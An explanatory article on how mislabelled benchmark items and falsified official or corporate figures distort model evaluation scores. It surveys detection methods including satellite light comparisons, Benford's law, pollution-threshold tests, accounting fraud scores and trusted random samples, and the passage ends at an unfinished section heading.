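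A perfect model agrees with a share 1 − e of the labels, so any model that scores higher must be matching some of the false ones. *TamilEOT* (2026), a dataset for detecting when a Tamil speaker on the telephone has finished talking, estimates that 97.1 per cent of its test labels are correct and treats scores much above that as agreement with the labellers' errors. The estimate is rough because it relies on one listener and 197 clips, but the best model scores 86 per cent, well below the limit.

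### Why shared errors inflate scores

Rearranging the last formula gives agreement = a − e + 2x. If a model's true accuracy stays the same, each false label it repeats adds two items to its score, because it gains credit for a wrong answer and makes one fewer mistake on the items with true labels. With 10 per cent of labels wrong, a model with a true accuracy of 90 per cent scores 80 per cent if it repeats no false labels, 82 if its errors are independent of them, and 100 if it makes exactly the same errors.

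Doctors have the same problem when they evaluate a new diagnostic test against an older, imperfect one. Two tests that use the same kind of swab can miss the same patients, and each shared miss then counts as agreement. *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (Obradović, 2022) re-examines the trial data for a rapid COVID-19 test. Compared with laboratory PCR tests, the rapid test seemed to miss 15.4 per cent of infections. If PCR itself finds 90 per cent of infections and never gives a false alarm, the rapid test missed between 20 and 23.9 per cent.

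Document classification has a model similar to Model B. RVL-CDIP is a standard test in which models sort 400,000 scanned pages, released through lawsuits against tobacco companies, into 16 categories. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) reports on a two-year review of every page, which found about 10.5 per cent of the labels erroneous. Some 5.2 per cent of pages fit none of the categories, 3.8 per cent belong in a different one, and 1.5 per cent fit more than one. The labels in the first two groups, 9.0 per cent of the total, are plainly wrong. The best published score is 98.8 per cent, which means that model disagreed with only 1.2 per cent of the test labels. If the test pages are typical of the collection, it therefore repeated a plainly wrong label on at least 7.8 per cent of them.

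Models can learn these errors because the errors follow the same pattern in the training and test pages. Of the pages labelled "letter" that the reviewers moved to another category, 84 per cent were memos. A model that learns from the training pages to call such memos letters is marked correct when it does so on the test pages. *The Achilles Heel of AI* (2025) describes a simulation of this effect, in which models kept high scores with up to 25 per cent of labels wrong, as long as the training and test sets contained the same errors.

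A model can be more accurate than the labels used to score it. Model A is 95 per cent accurate, and its labels are 90 per cent accurate. Larson and Leach write that this is impossible, and they are nearly right about a model that agrees with 98.8 per cent of the labels, because it can be right on at most about 92 per cent of pages.

The rankings also reversed on pages from outside the RVL-CDIP test. Two general-purpose image models with no training on RVL-CDIP matched only 54 and 56 per cent of its test labels, but they classified 92 and 93 per cent of 1,002 pages from other sources correctly. Image models trained on the original labels classified 61 to 71 per cent of those pages correctly, after scoring 22 to 28 points higher on the RVL-CDIP test. False labels explain only part of the reversal, because the test also has unusual category rules (bank checks count as budgets) and its pages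 are mostly old scans.

More capable models may be especially likely to reproduce errors in the labels. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) examined items whose labels human reviewers had corrected. On these items, larger image models predicted the original, wrong labels more often than smaller models did, and the corrected labels less often. The overall rankings stayed the same after the corrections, but some would have reversed if a moderately higher share of items had been mislabeled.

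False labels can also lower scores, particularly on tests made from questions that earlier models got wrong. A model can fail a question because the question is hard or because its label is false, so choosing questions that models failed also picks out false labels. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured this on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. About 11 per cent of all the labels were wrong, compared with 61 per cent of the labels on images that a group of 66 models all missed.

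Correcting many wrong labels can leave a score almost unchanged. On one "hard" test, the best model's score rose only from 64.3 to 65.3 per cent when Guo counted an answer as correct only if it named an object that human reviewers had found in the image. A quarter of the answers originally marked wrong were right, but 13 per cent of those marked right were wrong, so the corrections nearly cancelled out.

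All of these are honest errors, but the arithmetic is the same for falsified labels. Falsification usually pushes labels in one direction, so a model trained on earlier figures from the same source could learn the pattern and score higher on the test as a result.

### Machine-made labels for spine scans

Machine-made labels are a common source of shared errors, because the model that produces them often has the same training data as the model under test. Juni, Feragen and Parikh (2026) studied this in *False Confidence* using CSpineSeg, a public collection of 1,255 MRI scans of the neck. The task is to mark the vertebrae and the discs between them. For about 40 per cent of the scans, a researcher drew the outlines and a radiologist revised them. The dataset's creators then trained a model on these expert labels and used it to label the rest, without human review.

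No scan came with both expert and machine-made labels, so Juni and colleagues created a second set of labels for 76 test scans that experts had already labelled. They did this by training one model on 288 expert-labelled scans and using its output as the machine-made labels. The model under test had been trained on 318 expert-labelled and 480 machine-labelled scans. They scored its predictions twice, once against each set of test labels, using the Dice score, which measures the overlap between two outlines and is 1 when they are identical.

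The same predictions scored 0.897 against the expert labels and 0.973 against the machine-made ones. Juni and colleagues suggest this is because models trained on overlapping data come to resemble each other more than either resembles the truth, so they share systematic errors. The researchers had recreated the machine labels, but the result does not seem to depend on that. On the full test set of 228 scans, two-thirds of which had the dataset's own machine-made labels, the model averaged 0.947. This implies a score of about 0.972 on the machine-labelled scans, close to the 0.973 above.

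The choice of labels also changed the fairness results. The researchers ran 63 statistical tests for differences in performance by sex, race and age. None was significant with the expert labels, but 11 were with the machine-made ones, all of them for age. The gap between age groups was smaller with the machine-made labels, at 0.6 points on a 100-point scale instead of 2.7, but the scores within each group were also about four times less spread out. Statistical significance depends on the size of a gap relative to that spread, so the smaller gap was significant. Juni and colleagues consider the age difference real but too small to matter clinically.

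The study covers one hospital system and one type of model, and 76 scans is a small sample. It also treats the expert outlines as ground truth, but experts draw edges inconsistently. This lowers the first score, so part of the eight-point difference may be noise in the expert labels.

### Labels that answer a different question

Labels can also mislead because they measure something other than what the evaluator intended. In AI research, a hallucination is a false statement that a language model presents as fact. To test hallucination detectors, researchers often have a model answer quiz questions, then label each answer automatically by comparing it with a short reference answer.

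*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) separates two standards that this method can confuse, *reference faithfulness* and *factual correctness*. An answer is faithful if the reference supports everything in it. It is factually correct if it does not contradict the reference and contains no specific false claim. For a question about the capital of France with the reference "Paris", the answer "Paris, on the Seine" is factually correct but not faithful, because the reference doesn't mention the river.

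The researchers collected answers to 300 questions from each of three small language models. A human annotator judged the 900 answers for factual correctness and found hallucinations in 401. A second annotator checked 300 of them and agreed on 90 per cent. Seven AI models then labelled the same answers, first with instructions that asked for faithfulness and then with instructions that asked for factual correctness. Added up over the three answering models, the errors of three of these judges were:

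| Judge and standard | Correct answers flagged (of 499) | Hallucinations missed (of 401) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4, faithfulness | 381 | 4 |
| GPT-5.4, factual correctness | 76 | 47 |
| GPT-5-mini, faithfulness | 255 | 15 |
| GPT-5-mini, factual correctness | 58 | 66 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, faithfulness | 84 | 43 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, factual correctness | 54 | 58 |

Under the faithfulness instructions, GPT-5.4 flagged about three-quarters of the correct answers and Claude Opus 4.7 flagged far fewer, so a judge's general ability does not determine how it will apply a standard. The new instructions were also longer and more structured, but in a separate experiment with GPT-5-mini, only the change of standard made a detectable difference. The new instructions did not help every judge. Llama-3-8B, a small model, missed 260 of the 401 hallucinations under the factual standard.

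Extra detail caused many of the false alarms. When the researchers removed it, the share of correct answers flagged under the faithfulness instructions fell from 52.9 to 23.2 per cent. The error is systematic because longer answers are predictably more likely to be wrongly flagged.

False labels also distort comparisons between the models that wrote the answers. The human annotator found hallucinations in 114 of Gemma's answers, 134 of Llama's and 153 of Mistral's, out of 300 each. The counts from GPT-5.4's faithfulness labels were 238, 243 and 297. The order is the same, but Gemma's lead over Llama falls from 20 answers to 5. Mistral, which tends to write longer answers, appears to hallucinate in almost every one.

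## Testing official figures and company accounts for falsification

To tell how far false labels have distorted a score, an evaluator needs some estimate of how many are false, and a source that falsifies its figures will not supply one. Statisticians and accountants have developed tests for signs of falsification that don't require the source's cooperation. Some compare the published figures with a measurement that the publisher does not control. Others check the figures for patterns that honest reporting rarely produces. All of these tests sometimes flag honest figures or miss falsified ones.

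### Argentina's supermarket prices

The simplest test is to measure the same thing again. In January 2007 Argentina's government took control of INDEC, the national statistics institute, and dismissed the people who calculated the consumer price index. Official inflation stayed below 10 per cent that year, while expected inflation in surveys reached 30 per cent. Economists who collected their own prices also got higher figures, but the government replied that their samples were small and unrepresentative.

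Cavallo (2013), in *Online and Official Price Indexes*, used software to record every price on supermarket websites, every day from October 2007 to March 2011. The average retailer listed about 20,750 products. Cavallo averaged the price changes within each category of goods, weighted the categories as Argentina's statistics agency, INDEC, does, and compared the result with the official figures for the same categories. To check the method, he first tried it in Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Venezuela. The average online inflation rate was close to the official rate in all four countries, but more than twice the official rate in Argentina.

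| Country | Online inflation, yearly average | Official inflation, same goods |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chile | 3.00% | 3.19% |
| Venezuela | 27.43% | 29.38% |
| Argentina | 20.14% | 8.38% |

Without the other countries, the Argentine gap might have been a peculiarity of online prices.

The official and online inflation rates in Argentina differed in level but rose and fell together, with a higher monthly correlation than in any of the other four countries. This would be odd if the supermarket were unrepresentative, because an unrepresentative shop's inflation usually diverges from the official rate in the short run first, as it did in Brazil. Cavallo built an index from a third of each day's online inflation, and it closely resembled the official one. He infers that someone probably reduced the final figure, which only a handful of people see, since changing thousands of individual prices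 would have involved much of the institute's staff.

He also tested several innocent explanations. Prices at a second supermarket, which sold only online and to wealthier customers, rose much faster than the official index. So did the prices of 597 products that had been under government price controls. A basket of 45 foods, matched to the one INDEC uses to measure extreme poverty, rose by 91 per cent, compared with 31 per cent for INDEC's own version. It is also unlikely that the supermarket raised prices only on its website. The main online index more than doubled over the period while the official one rose by 35 per cent, so website customers would have ended up paying about 50 per cent more than people in the shop.

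The false inflation rate also affected other statistics. Calculated with online prices, the share of Argentines in extreme poverty in early 2011 was 6.69 per cent instead of the official 2.5, and economic growth was about 0.5 per cent instead of 10. An evaluator who had dropped every question about Argentine inflation would still have had false labels for poverty and growth. The official data alone contained a clue. The GDP deflator, the price index that statisticians use to take inflation out of GDP, moved closely with consumer prices from 1994 to 2006, but from 2007 it rose considerably faster. Cavallo's explanation is that few voters follow the deflator, and that using the low inflation figure there would have produced growth rates too high to be believed.

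Two measurements can also disagree when neither is falsified. Online inflation in Venezuela peaked six months before official inflation, possibly because government-owned supermarkets, which made up a quarter of the official sample, were slower to raise prices. Someone who compared only those six months might have suspected falsification. Cavallo's Argentine prices came from one city and covered just under half of the consumer price index by weight, so they can't establish the overall inflation rate exactly. But timing or coverage can't easily explain a gap this large that lasts three and a half years, so the Argentine comparison is about as strong as outside evidence of falsification gets.

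### Light seen from space

Economists check reported GDP against satellite images of the earth at night, because growing economies usually give off more light and no statistics office controls the satellites. *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (Martinez, 2022) tests whether the same increase in light goes with more reported growth in autocracies than in democracies. It uses data on 184 countries from 1992 to 2013, with ratings of political freedom from Freedom House, an American research organisation.

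The statistic is an elasticity, the percentage change in reported GDP associated with a 1 per cent change in light. Suppose that 10 per cent more light is associated with 3 per cent more reported GDP in democracies and 4.05 per cent more in autocracies. If light follows true growth equally well in both, the autocracies are overstating their growth by a factor of 4.05/3, or 1.35. The main estimate in Martinez is this size, and it implies that an autocracy with true growth of 2 per cent reports 2.7 per cent.

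The result depends on whether light follows growth equally well in both groups. Martinez controls for many differences between countries, including level of development and economic structure. He also finds that the gap widens when a government has more to gain from exaggerating or faces fewer checks. There is no obvious reason for street lighting to vary in that way, so this pattern is better evidence of falsification than the 35 per cent figure.

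Random error in the satellite readings pushes an estimated elasticity towards zero, and *Measuring Quarterly Economic Growth from Outer Space*, a World Bank working paper, treats the size of this error as varying by country. Even equal error could have unequal effects. If growth is steadier in democracies, for example, the same amount of error makes up a larger share of the measured changes in their light. Their estimated elasticity would then be lower than that of autocracies even if every government reported honestly.

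Geography can also make the measured elasticity differ between two countries that both report honestly. *Aggregation Bias in Proxy Measurement* (2026) proves that the elasticity depends partly on the size of the areas compared and on how unevenly activity is spread within them. In Italy and the United States, it is close to one for the smallest areas. In Indonesia, it is lower for districts and rises towards one when the researchers combine them into provinces.

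A weak statistics office could also be mistaken for a dishonest one. The statistical model in *Illuminating Economic Growth* (Hu and Yao, 2019) lets the error in official GDP depend on a country's statistical capacity. Random mistakes in GDP would not raise the elasticity, but systematic ones could. For example, an underfunded office that counts the output of large, brightly lit factories but misses small farms would overstate growth whenever workers moved from farms to factories.

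Satellite data on night-time lights have defects. According to *Poverty Mapping* (2026), a review of methods for locating poverty, pioneers of the technique warned that very bright areas saturate the sensor and that lighting regulations and industrial flares distort the readings. Martinez's data come from an older generation of satellites. Gibson, Jiang and Zhang studied typhoons in the Philippines in *Are disaster impact estimates distorted by errors in popular night-time lights data?* and found that the estimated economic damage was more than 50 per cent larger with the older data than with data from a newer instrument. In a separate review, Gibson, Olivia and Boe-Gibson warn particularly about comparisons over time, which a test of growth rates requires.

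GDP figures can also change a great deal after publication. Goes, a researcher at Colorado State University, found that between 2005 and 2020 the World Bank's main database gave four different values for Equatorial Guinea's growth in 2000, from 1.47 to 18.2 per cent. The result of a test on that country would depend on when the tester downloaded the data.

The calculation seems sound. An anonymous replication page, *Martinez (2022)*, reports that a translated version of the original code gives 0.0216 for the key coefficient; the published value is 0.022. But rerunning the code on the same data can't show why the elasticities differ. The 35 per cent is also an average over many regimes, so dividing every autocracy's reported growth by 1.35 would correct some labels but make others less accurate.

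More recent satellite methods can estimate activity in small areas, but *Aggregation Bias* finds that light predicts the level of local income or output only after researchers calibrate it with local figures. If those figures come from the government under suspicion, the check is not independent.

### First digits

Some tests need no second measurement. In many collections of numbers, such as town populations or the entries in a set of accounts, low first digits are more common than high ones. The astronomer Simon Newcomb noticed this in 1881 and the physicist Frank Benford rediscovered it, as Harford (2011), in *Look out for No. 1*, recounts. *Benford's law* gives the expected share of numbers whose first digit is *d*:

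P(d) = log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

Many sets of figures roughly follow Benford's law, under which 30.1 per cent of numbers begin with 1, 17.6 per cent with 2 and only 4.6 per cent with 9. Steady growth is one reason for the pattern. A town of 1,000 people has to double before its population begins with a 2, but a town of 9,000 needs to grow by only 11 per cent to reach 10,000, which begins with a 1. If both grow at the same steady rate, the first digit stays at 1 more than six times as long as it stays at 9. People who invent numbers tend to use first digits more evenly than the law predicts.

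To test a set of figures against Benford's law, a statistician counts how often each digit from 1 to 9 comes first, subtracts the count the law predicts, squares the difference and divides it by the predicted count. The nine results are then added up, and a large total means a poor fit. In *Fact and Fiction in EU-Governmental Economic Data* (2011), the economist Bernhard Rauch and three colleagues applied a Benford test to figures that EU governments had sent to Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, choosing those relevant to the EU's limits on government deficits. Greece's data had the worst fit of any country that uses the euro. *Statistics could have detected manipulated Greek finances* (Muller, 2011) adds that the data included about 130 values per country per year over eleven years, and that Greece stood out in 2000, just before it adopted the euro.

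Greek governments did report false deficits. A report in May 2000 put the 1999 deficit at 1.6 per cent of GDP, well under the 3 per cent limit for joining the euro. Later corrections raised it to 5.8 per cent, according to *The Greek data crises*. In October 2009 Greece revised its 2008 deficit from 5.0 to 7.7 per cent of GDP and its planned deficit for 2009 from 3.7 to 12.5 per cent. The European Commission (2010) attributes the larger revision partly to the economic crisis and to overspending in an election year, though press accounts often cite it as the measure of the deception.

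That makes Greece a limited success for the digit test. Rauch and his colleagues published after the scandal, so they knew which country should fit worst. Eurostat had already examined the accounts and concluded in 2004 that Greece had misreported its deficits and debts since 1997. Harford notes that Romania, Latvia and Belgium also fitted badly, while Portugal, Italy and Spain looked normal. The test can't show whether Belgium's figures were false or just unusual.

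A sample of 130 numbers is small for a Benford's law test. About 39 of them should begin with 1, but by chance alone the count will range from 29 to 49 in 95% of samples. If a finance ministry falsifies only the total deficit, it changes at most one first digit in 130. The test is better at detecting many figures invented from scratch.

A Benford's law test also cannot detect falsification that multiplies every figure by the same amount. If the true figures follow the law exactly, the multiplication leaves the distribution of first digits unchanged. A government that cut every entry to a third of its true value, much as Argentina seems to have done with inflation, would pass. Plenty of unfalsified data also do not follow the law, particularly when the numbers cover a narrow range. If most countries keep their deficits near a legal limit of 3 per cent, an excess of 2s and 3s as first digits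 is to be expected.

*Deficit versus social statistics* (Rauch, Göttsche and colleagues, 2014) compared each country's deficit data with its social security statistics, which governments have less reason to falsify. In all but one of the 27 EU member states, the social security figures fitted Benford's law better. The researchers conclude that incorrect reporting of deficits is widespread in Europe. However, the two kinds of data may differ in range and composition everywhere, which would produce the same result without any dishonesty. The near-unanimity across countries fits that explanation at least as well, since 26 governments are unlikely to have all falsified their deficits.

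### Blue-sky days in Chinese cities

People who falsify a figure to reach a target often stop once they have reached it. In China, the target was an air pollution index of 100 or below, and a day that met it counted as a "blue-sky day". In an annual environmental assessment, a city's score for blue-sky days rose in a straight line from zero at 30 per cent of days to 20 points at 85 per cent, so each extra day in that range was worth about a tenth of a point. Officials' promotions depended partly on these results. Chen, Jin and colleagues explain in *Gaming in Air Pollution Data* that cities also needed a minimum share of blue-sky days to qualify for a national award, 80 per cent from 2003 and 85 per cent from 2007.

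The air on a day with an index of 99 is almost the same as on a day with 101, but only the first day earns credit. Ghanem and Zhang (2013), in *Effortless Perfection*, therefore looked for a sudden drop in the number of days as pollution passed the cut-off. They had confidential daily readings from 113 cities for 2001 to 2010. If f₋ is the frequency of readings just below the cut-off and f₊ the frequency just above it, the statistic is

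θ = ln f₊ − ln f₋

If 30 days fall in a narrow band below the cut-off and 20 fall in an equal band above it, θ is ln(20/30), or about −0.41. Dividing θ by its margin of error gives a score that falls below −1.645 about 5 per cent of the time in unfalsified data. Ghanem and Zhang flagged a city when its score was below −1.645.

For PM10, the airborne particles that caused about 74 per cent of the days above the limit, the test flagged 61 of 111 cities. Chance alone would have produced five or six flags. The test found no comparable drops at two other concentrations, where officials had nothing to gain from false readings, so a general quirk of the instruments is unlikely to explain the flags.

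Honest reductions in pollution, such as closing factories near the end of a bad year, also produce more days below the limit. But they should shift the readings smoothly, without a sharp break at the limit, because officials cannot control the wind and a city's daily figure is an average over several monitoring stations. Ghanem and Zhang's argument is convincing for large cities, though they describe their findings only as "consistent with manipulation". Officials could also produce a sharp break without inventing numbers. The rules required only 12 hours of valid particle readings a day, so a city could discard its dirtiest hours and blame faulty equipment.

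The way an analyst prepares the data can create or hide a jump in the number of days at a cut-off. For sulphur dioxide, the formula that converts concentrations into the air pollution index changes at exactly 100. Even without falsification, there would be three times as many days per index point just above the cut-off as just below it, which masks any falsification that moves days below the cut-off. Ghanem and Zhang avoided this problem by testing the concentrations instead of the index. Their results also depend somewhat on how wide a band they use on each side of the cut-off.

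The sulphur dioxide results raise a further doubt. This pollutant caused only about 9 per cent of the days above the limit, so officials had little reason to falsify it, yet the test flagged 26 cities. Either some officials falsified those readings anyway, or the false-alarm rate is higher than 5 per cent, in which case some of the 61 flags for particles are also false.

The test misses an official who subtracts the same amount from every reading, because this shifts the whole distribution without creating an edge. Ghanem and Zhang consider such methods unlikely because cities report daily and cannot know the year's distribution in advance, but an official does not need to know the distribution to subtract a constant.

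To find out when falsification happens, one study paired neighbouring cities in the same province and compared their air pollution index values on days with similar visibility, wind, temperature and rain. The weather data came from stations with no stake in the results. Nine of the thirteen pairs showed unexplained differences, mostly on clear days with little wind, when few residents would question a good pollution report. The comparison assumes that neighbouring cities with the same weather have the same air quality, which may be wrong if only one of them has a steelworks.

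Better evidence came when the central government automated the monitoring stations and began to receive their readings directly. Greenstone, He and colleagues found that reported pollution rose, but satellite measurements showed no change in actual pollution. The earlier local reports had therefore been too low. RT Magazine's *Local Monitoring Stations Under-report Air Pollution in China* describes another independent check, in which researchers found significant differences between readings from local stations and those from monitors at US embassies and consulates in five cities.

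The two methods give different answers about which cities falsified most. Ghanem and Zhang's evidence tends to be clearer in richer cities, while Greenstone and colleagues find more under-reporting in poorer ones. These findings may be compatible. A test at the cut-off measures how confident an analyst can be that the readings have a discontinuity there, and a city that understates every reading by a third might have none. An evaluator who used the cut-off test to rank cities by honesty could therefore get the order badly wrong.

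### Company accounts

When a company invents a sale, its reported revenue increases, but no customer pays, so the amount that customers owe increases too. Tests of company accounts check for such side effects. The best known is the M-score, which Messod Beneish published in *The Detection of Earnings Manipulation* (1999). It is a weighted sum of eight numbers calculated from two consecutive annual reports, minus 4.84.

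| Component | Weight | Reason for suspicion when it is high |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unpaid customer bills relative to sales, this year ÷ last year | 0.920 | Sales may be fictitious or premature |
| Gross profit margin, last year ÷ this year | 0.528 | Managers have bad news to hide |
| Share of less tangible long-term assets, this year ÷ last year | 0.404 | Costs may be recorded as assets |
| Sales, this year ÷ last year | 0.892 | Managers are under pressure to keep growing |
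| Depreciation rate, last year ÷ this year | 0.115 | Slower depreciation raises profit |
| Overheads relative to sales, this year ÷ last year | −0.172 | Efficiency is falling |
| Debt relative to assets, this year ÷ last year | −0.327 | Lenders may be imposing conditions |
| Profit not backed by cash, as a share of assets | 4.679 | Profit may exist only on paper |

The negative weights for overheads and debt contradict the reasoning in the last column because Beneish estimated the weights from past cases instead of choosing them. A company where nothing changes, and whose profits all arrive as cash, scores −2.48. A common threshold for suspicion is −1.78. Suppose an honest company's sales grow by 30 per cent and it gives new customers longer to pay, so the ratio of unpaid bills to sales rises by half. These changes add 0.27 and 0.46, which raises the score to −1.75, above the threshold. Beneish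 reports that his model identified about half of the manipulators before the public learned of them.

A program can use machine learning to find the warning signs of fraud. Yang Bao, Bin Ke and colleagues trained a large set of decision trees on 28 items taken straight from company accounts (*Detecting Accounting Fraud in Publicly Traded U.S. Firms Using a Machine Learning Approach*, 2020). Fraud cases are rare, so the training method repeatedly discarded most of the non-fraud examples to balance the two groups. The model had a 0.725 chance of ranking a randomly chosen fraud above a randomly chosen non-fraud, compared with 0.672 for an earlier model based on financial ratios and 0.5 for guessing.

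The accounting researcher Stephen Walker disputed this in a 2021 critique in *Econ Journal Watch*. His main concern was that if a model sees one year of a long-running fraud in training and another in the test, it can succeed by recognising the company. Bao and his colleagues had taken steps to prevent this, but Walker argued that they had coded some multi-year cases inconsistently and that much of the model's advantage depended on it. They defended their work in a reply and later published a correction to the original article. Whoever is right, the advantage was modest to begin with, and the labelling of a few long frauds could affect it.

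### When "no fraud found" is the label

Fraud detectors have a further problem that better coding cannot solve. Their "yes" labels usually come from cases that a regulator pursued, and every other company is labeled "no", including any that committed fraud but have not yet been caught.

In *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2024), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales estimated how many frauds go undetected by studying the former clients of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, which collapsed in 2002. These companies all had to find new auditors, and investors and journalists examined their accounts unusually closely, so frauds that had begun earlier were much more likely to be discovered. Dyck and his colleagues compared the rate of discovery at these companies with the rate elsewhere and estimated that only a third of frauds are detected in normal times. They also estimated that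 10 per cent of large listed American companies commit fraud in any year, with a range of 7 to 14 per cent.

The method assumes that Andersen's clients had been no more dishonest than other companies. If they had been more dishonest, the true rate of detection elsewhere would be higher than a third. But some frauds surely escaped even the closer scrutiny, which would make the true rate lower.

If these estimates hold for a group of 1,000 large companies, 100 commit fraud, and regulators and others catch 33 of them. The other 67 are among the 967 companies labelled "no fraud", so about 7 per cent of the companies with that label are fraudulent. The labels miss 67 of the 100 fraudulent companies, so the error rate *e1* is 0.67. If no company is wrongly accused, *e0* is zero and Youden's index is only 0.33.

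Suppose a perfect detector flags all 100 frauds. An evaluator who uses the official labels would count 67 of these flags as false alarms. A detector that had learned to predict only which frauds get caught would flag the other 33 and receive a perfect score.

Official statistics have the same weakness. Before 2004, an evaluator could have listed Greece's deficit figures as a series with no known falsification. The EU's checking system was not designed to detect falsification. Fraud Intelligence's *Greece accused of fraud over debt statistics* quotes a Commission report as saying that statistical agencies "are supposed to cooperate in good faith".

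### Forgers who know the tests

Forgers can also learn from published tests what to avoid. Anyone with a spreadsheet can generate figures that follow Benford's law, and some forgers produce them without trying. Harford reports that the returns Bernard Madoff invented for his investors passed the test. A finance director can calculate the company's M-score before publishing the accounts and move a few items until the score falls below the threshold.

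False figures are harder to reconcile with independent measurements, so forgers sometimes target the people who make those measurements. In February 2011, Argentine economists received letters that imposed large fines and threatened prison if they kept publishing their own inflation estimates. Most stopped, and seven provinces announced that they would stop publishing theirs. Cavallo could continue because his software collected prices remotely. *Real Time Inflation Measurement* (Cavallo, 2021), the slides for a later talk, reports that the government had also tried to identify the shops in the official sample. With that list, officials could have pressed only those shops to hold down prices, and statisticians would have recorded real but unrepresentative prices.

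When China automated its pollution monitoring, tampering moved to the sensors. Caixin Global's *Northern China Chokes on Fake Emissions Data* (2017) reports that police in Xi'an arrested five environmental officials for sabotage that included stuffing cotton yarn into the pipes of air-quality detectors. The article also describes consultants who specialise in falsifying factories' emissions data. Reliable data transmission does not protect against a blocked pipe, but comparing the detector's readings with those from a satellite or a nearby monitor might reveal it.

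The pressure to falsify can also move to a different set of records. *E vs G* (2025) links the automatic air monitors to earnings manipulation by Chinese companies. An evaluator who switches from a newly exposed source to a related one should check whether the same people have a reason to falsify both.

Comparing official figures with an outside record works even when the forger knows about it, provided the forger can't influence that record. For tests that use only the official figures, an evaluator can delay announcing which tests will be used, or apply new tests to old data that the forger can no longer adjust.

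### What a flag justifies

Even a good test produces many false alarms when falsification is rare. Suppose an evaluator tests 200 statistical series, 10 of which are falsified. The test catches 80 per cent of the falsified series and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the honest ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Falsified | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Honest | 9.5 | 180.5 | 190 |
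| Total | 17.5 | 182.5 | 200 |

On average, 8 of 17.5 flags are right, or 46 per cent. A flag therefore raises the probability of falsification from 5 per cent to 46 per cent, but a flagged series is still slightly more likely to be genuine than falsified. If 20 per cent of the series were falsified, 80 per cent of the same test's flags would be right. The evaluator rarely knows which situation applies, because the share of falsified series is itself in doubt.

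When forgers adapt to the test, it flags fewer series and a smaller share of its flags are correct. If it now catches only 20 per cent of the 10 falsified series, it finds 2 and still flags 9.5 honest ones, so only 17 per cent of its flags are correct. Of the 188.5 unflagged series, 8 are falsified, or 4.2 per cent, which is only slightly below the 5 per cent rate before the test.

A second test can help. If it has the original error rates and its mistakes are independent of the first test's, 6.4 falsified and about 0.5 honest series will fail both, so 93 per cent of the series that fail both will be falsified. In practice, different tests often make mistakes for the same reason. Staff who round their readings to convenient numbers can produce both odd digits and a cluster of values at a round threshold, so tests for each will flag an honest office. A digit test and a satellite comparison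 share fewer sources of error, so agreement between them is stronger evidence.

A flag therefore justifies a closer check of the series, but an evaluator who takes it as proof of falsification will often be wrong. Reversing the labels of all flagged series in the example would make more labels wrong than it corrected. Deleting those series would remove 9.5 honest ones and leave two falsified ones in the test set. It is better to keep the original labels, mark the flagged ones as doubtful, and calculate each model's score with and without them. If the ranking doesn't change, the investigation can wait. If it does, someone needs to examine the records behind the figures, such as station logs, invoices or tax returns, as auditors and Eurostat's inspectors did in Greece.

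## Checking a random sample against independent evidence

An evaluator who distrusts a source can pick some of its labels at random and determine the true value of each from evidence the source does not control. The checked items form a *trusted sample*. Unlike the tests in the previous section, which flag suspicious figures, a trusted sample lets the evaluator estimate how many of the source's labels are false.

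The evaluator cannot get that number from the suspect labels alone, because a disagreement between a model and a label does not show which is wrong. Suppose a test has 10,000 labels, 10 per cent of them false, and a model agrees with 86 per cent of the labels but is right on 95 per cent of the items, like Model A earlier. The evaluator knows only the agreement rate and checks 400 random items. On average, 40 of them have false labels, and the model is right on 38 of those. It is also right on 342 of the 360 items with true labels, which makes 380 right answers, or 95 per cent. The evaluator can also use these 400 items to estimate the error rates *e1* and *e0*, and how often the model repeats a false label.

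The *standard error* is the typical distance between an estimate and the truth that comes from the luck of the draw. For a true accuracy of 0.95 and 400 checked items it is

√(0.95 × 0.05 / 400) = 0.011, or 1.1 points

The precision of an error rate estimated from a random sample depends on the number of items checked and hardly at all on the size of the test, so 400 checks would be about as informative for a test with a million labels as for a smaller test.

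### Drawing the sample

The calculation holds only if the evaluator picks the items to check at random. A sample of items that look odd will contain too many false labels, and a sample that the source recommends will contain too few. An investigator who finds one false label and then checks its neighbours is no longer sampling at random. Statisticians can allow for this, but *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most current methods for AI evaluation assume a sampling scheme fixed in advance.

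It helps to divide the items into groups, or *strata*, by who would gain from a false label and in which direction, and to draw a random sample within each group. If heavy betting affects only 2 per cent of the items, a plain random sample of 400 will contain about eight of them, too few to estimate their error rate. The evaluator can check 100 items from that group instead, then weight each group's result by its share of the test.

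If the source finds out which items are in the sample, it can correct those labels, leave its other false labels in place, and appear honest. The evaluator should therefore save a copy of all the labels before drawing the sample, and tell nobody outside the team which items were drawn until the checks are finished. Keeping the random seed, the number the computer used to generate the draw, lets the evaluator show later that nobody picked the items by hand.

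### What counts as independent evidence

Evidence is independent if the person who could have falsified the label could not also have changed the evidence. A bank's record of a customer's payment is independent evidence of a company's sale, but a copy of the invoice from the company's files is not. For a day's highest temperature, readings from nearby stations run by other operators are independent.

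Some items will have no evidence either way. Dropping them is risky, because people who falsify records have a reason to destroy the supporting documents. If 20 of the 400 items remain unresolved, the evaluator can calculate the score twice, first counting the model as right on all 20 and then as wrong. The two scores differ by five percentage points, which is more than the sampling error, so time is better spent investigating the unresolved items than enlarging the sample.

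Human checkers also make mistakes. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked doctoral-level specialists to judge claims in AI-written research reports on subjects in which they had published. About a quarter of the items were hidden tests whose answers the researchers already knew. Some were accurate claims with a clear citation, and the others were real sentences to which the researchers had added an error. The specialists judged only 60.8 per cent of the hidden items correctly, although their pay depended partly on passing. In the final test set, 120 of the 143 hidden claims contained an added error, so a checker who rejected everything would have scored 84 per cent. These items were unusually hard, and verifying one claim could take hours. Looking up a temperature is easier, but any evaluator can include items with known answers in the same way to estimate how often the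 checkers are right.

### Combining the sample with the suspect labels

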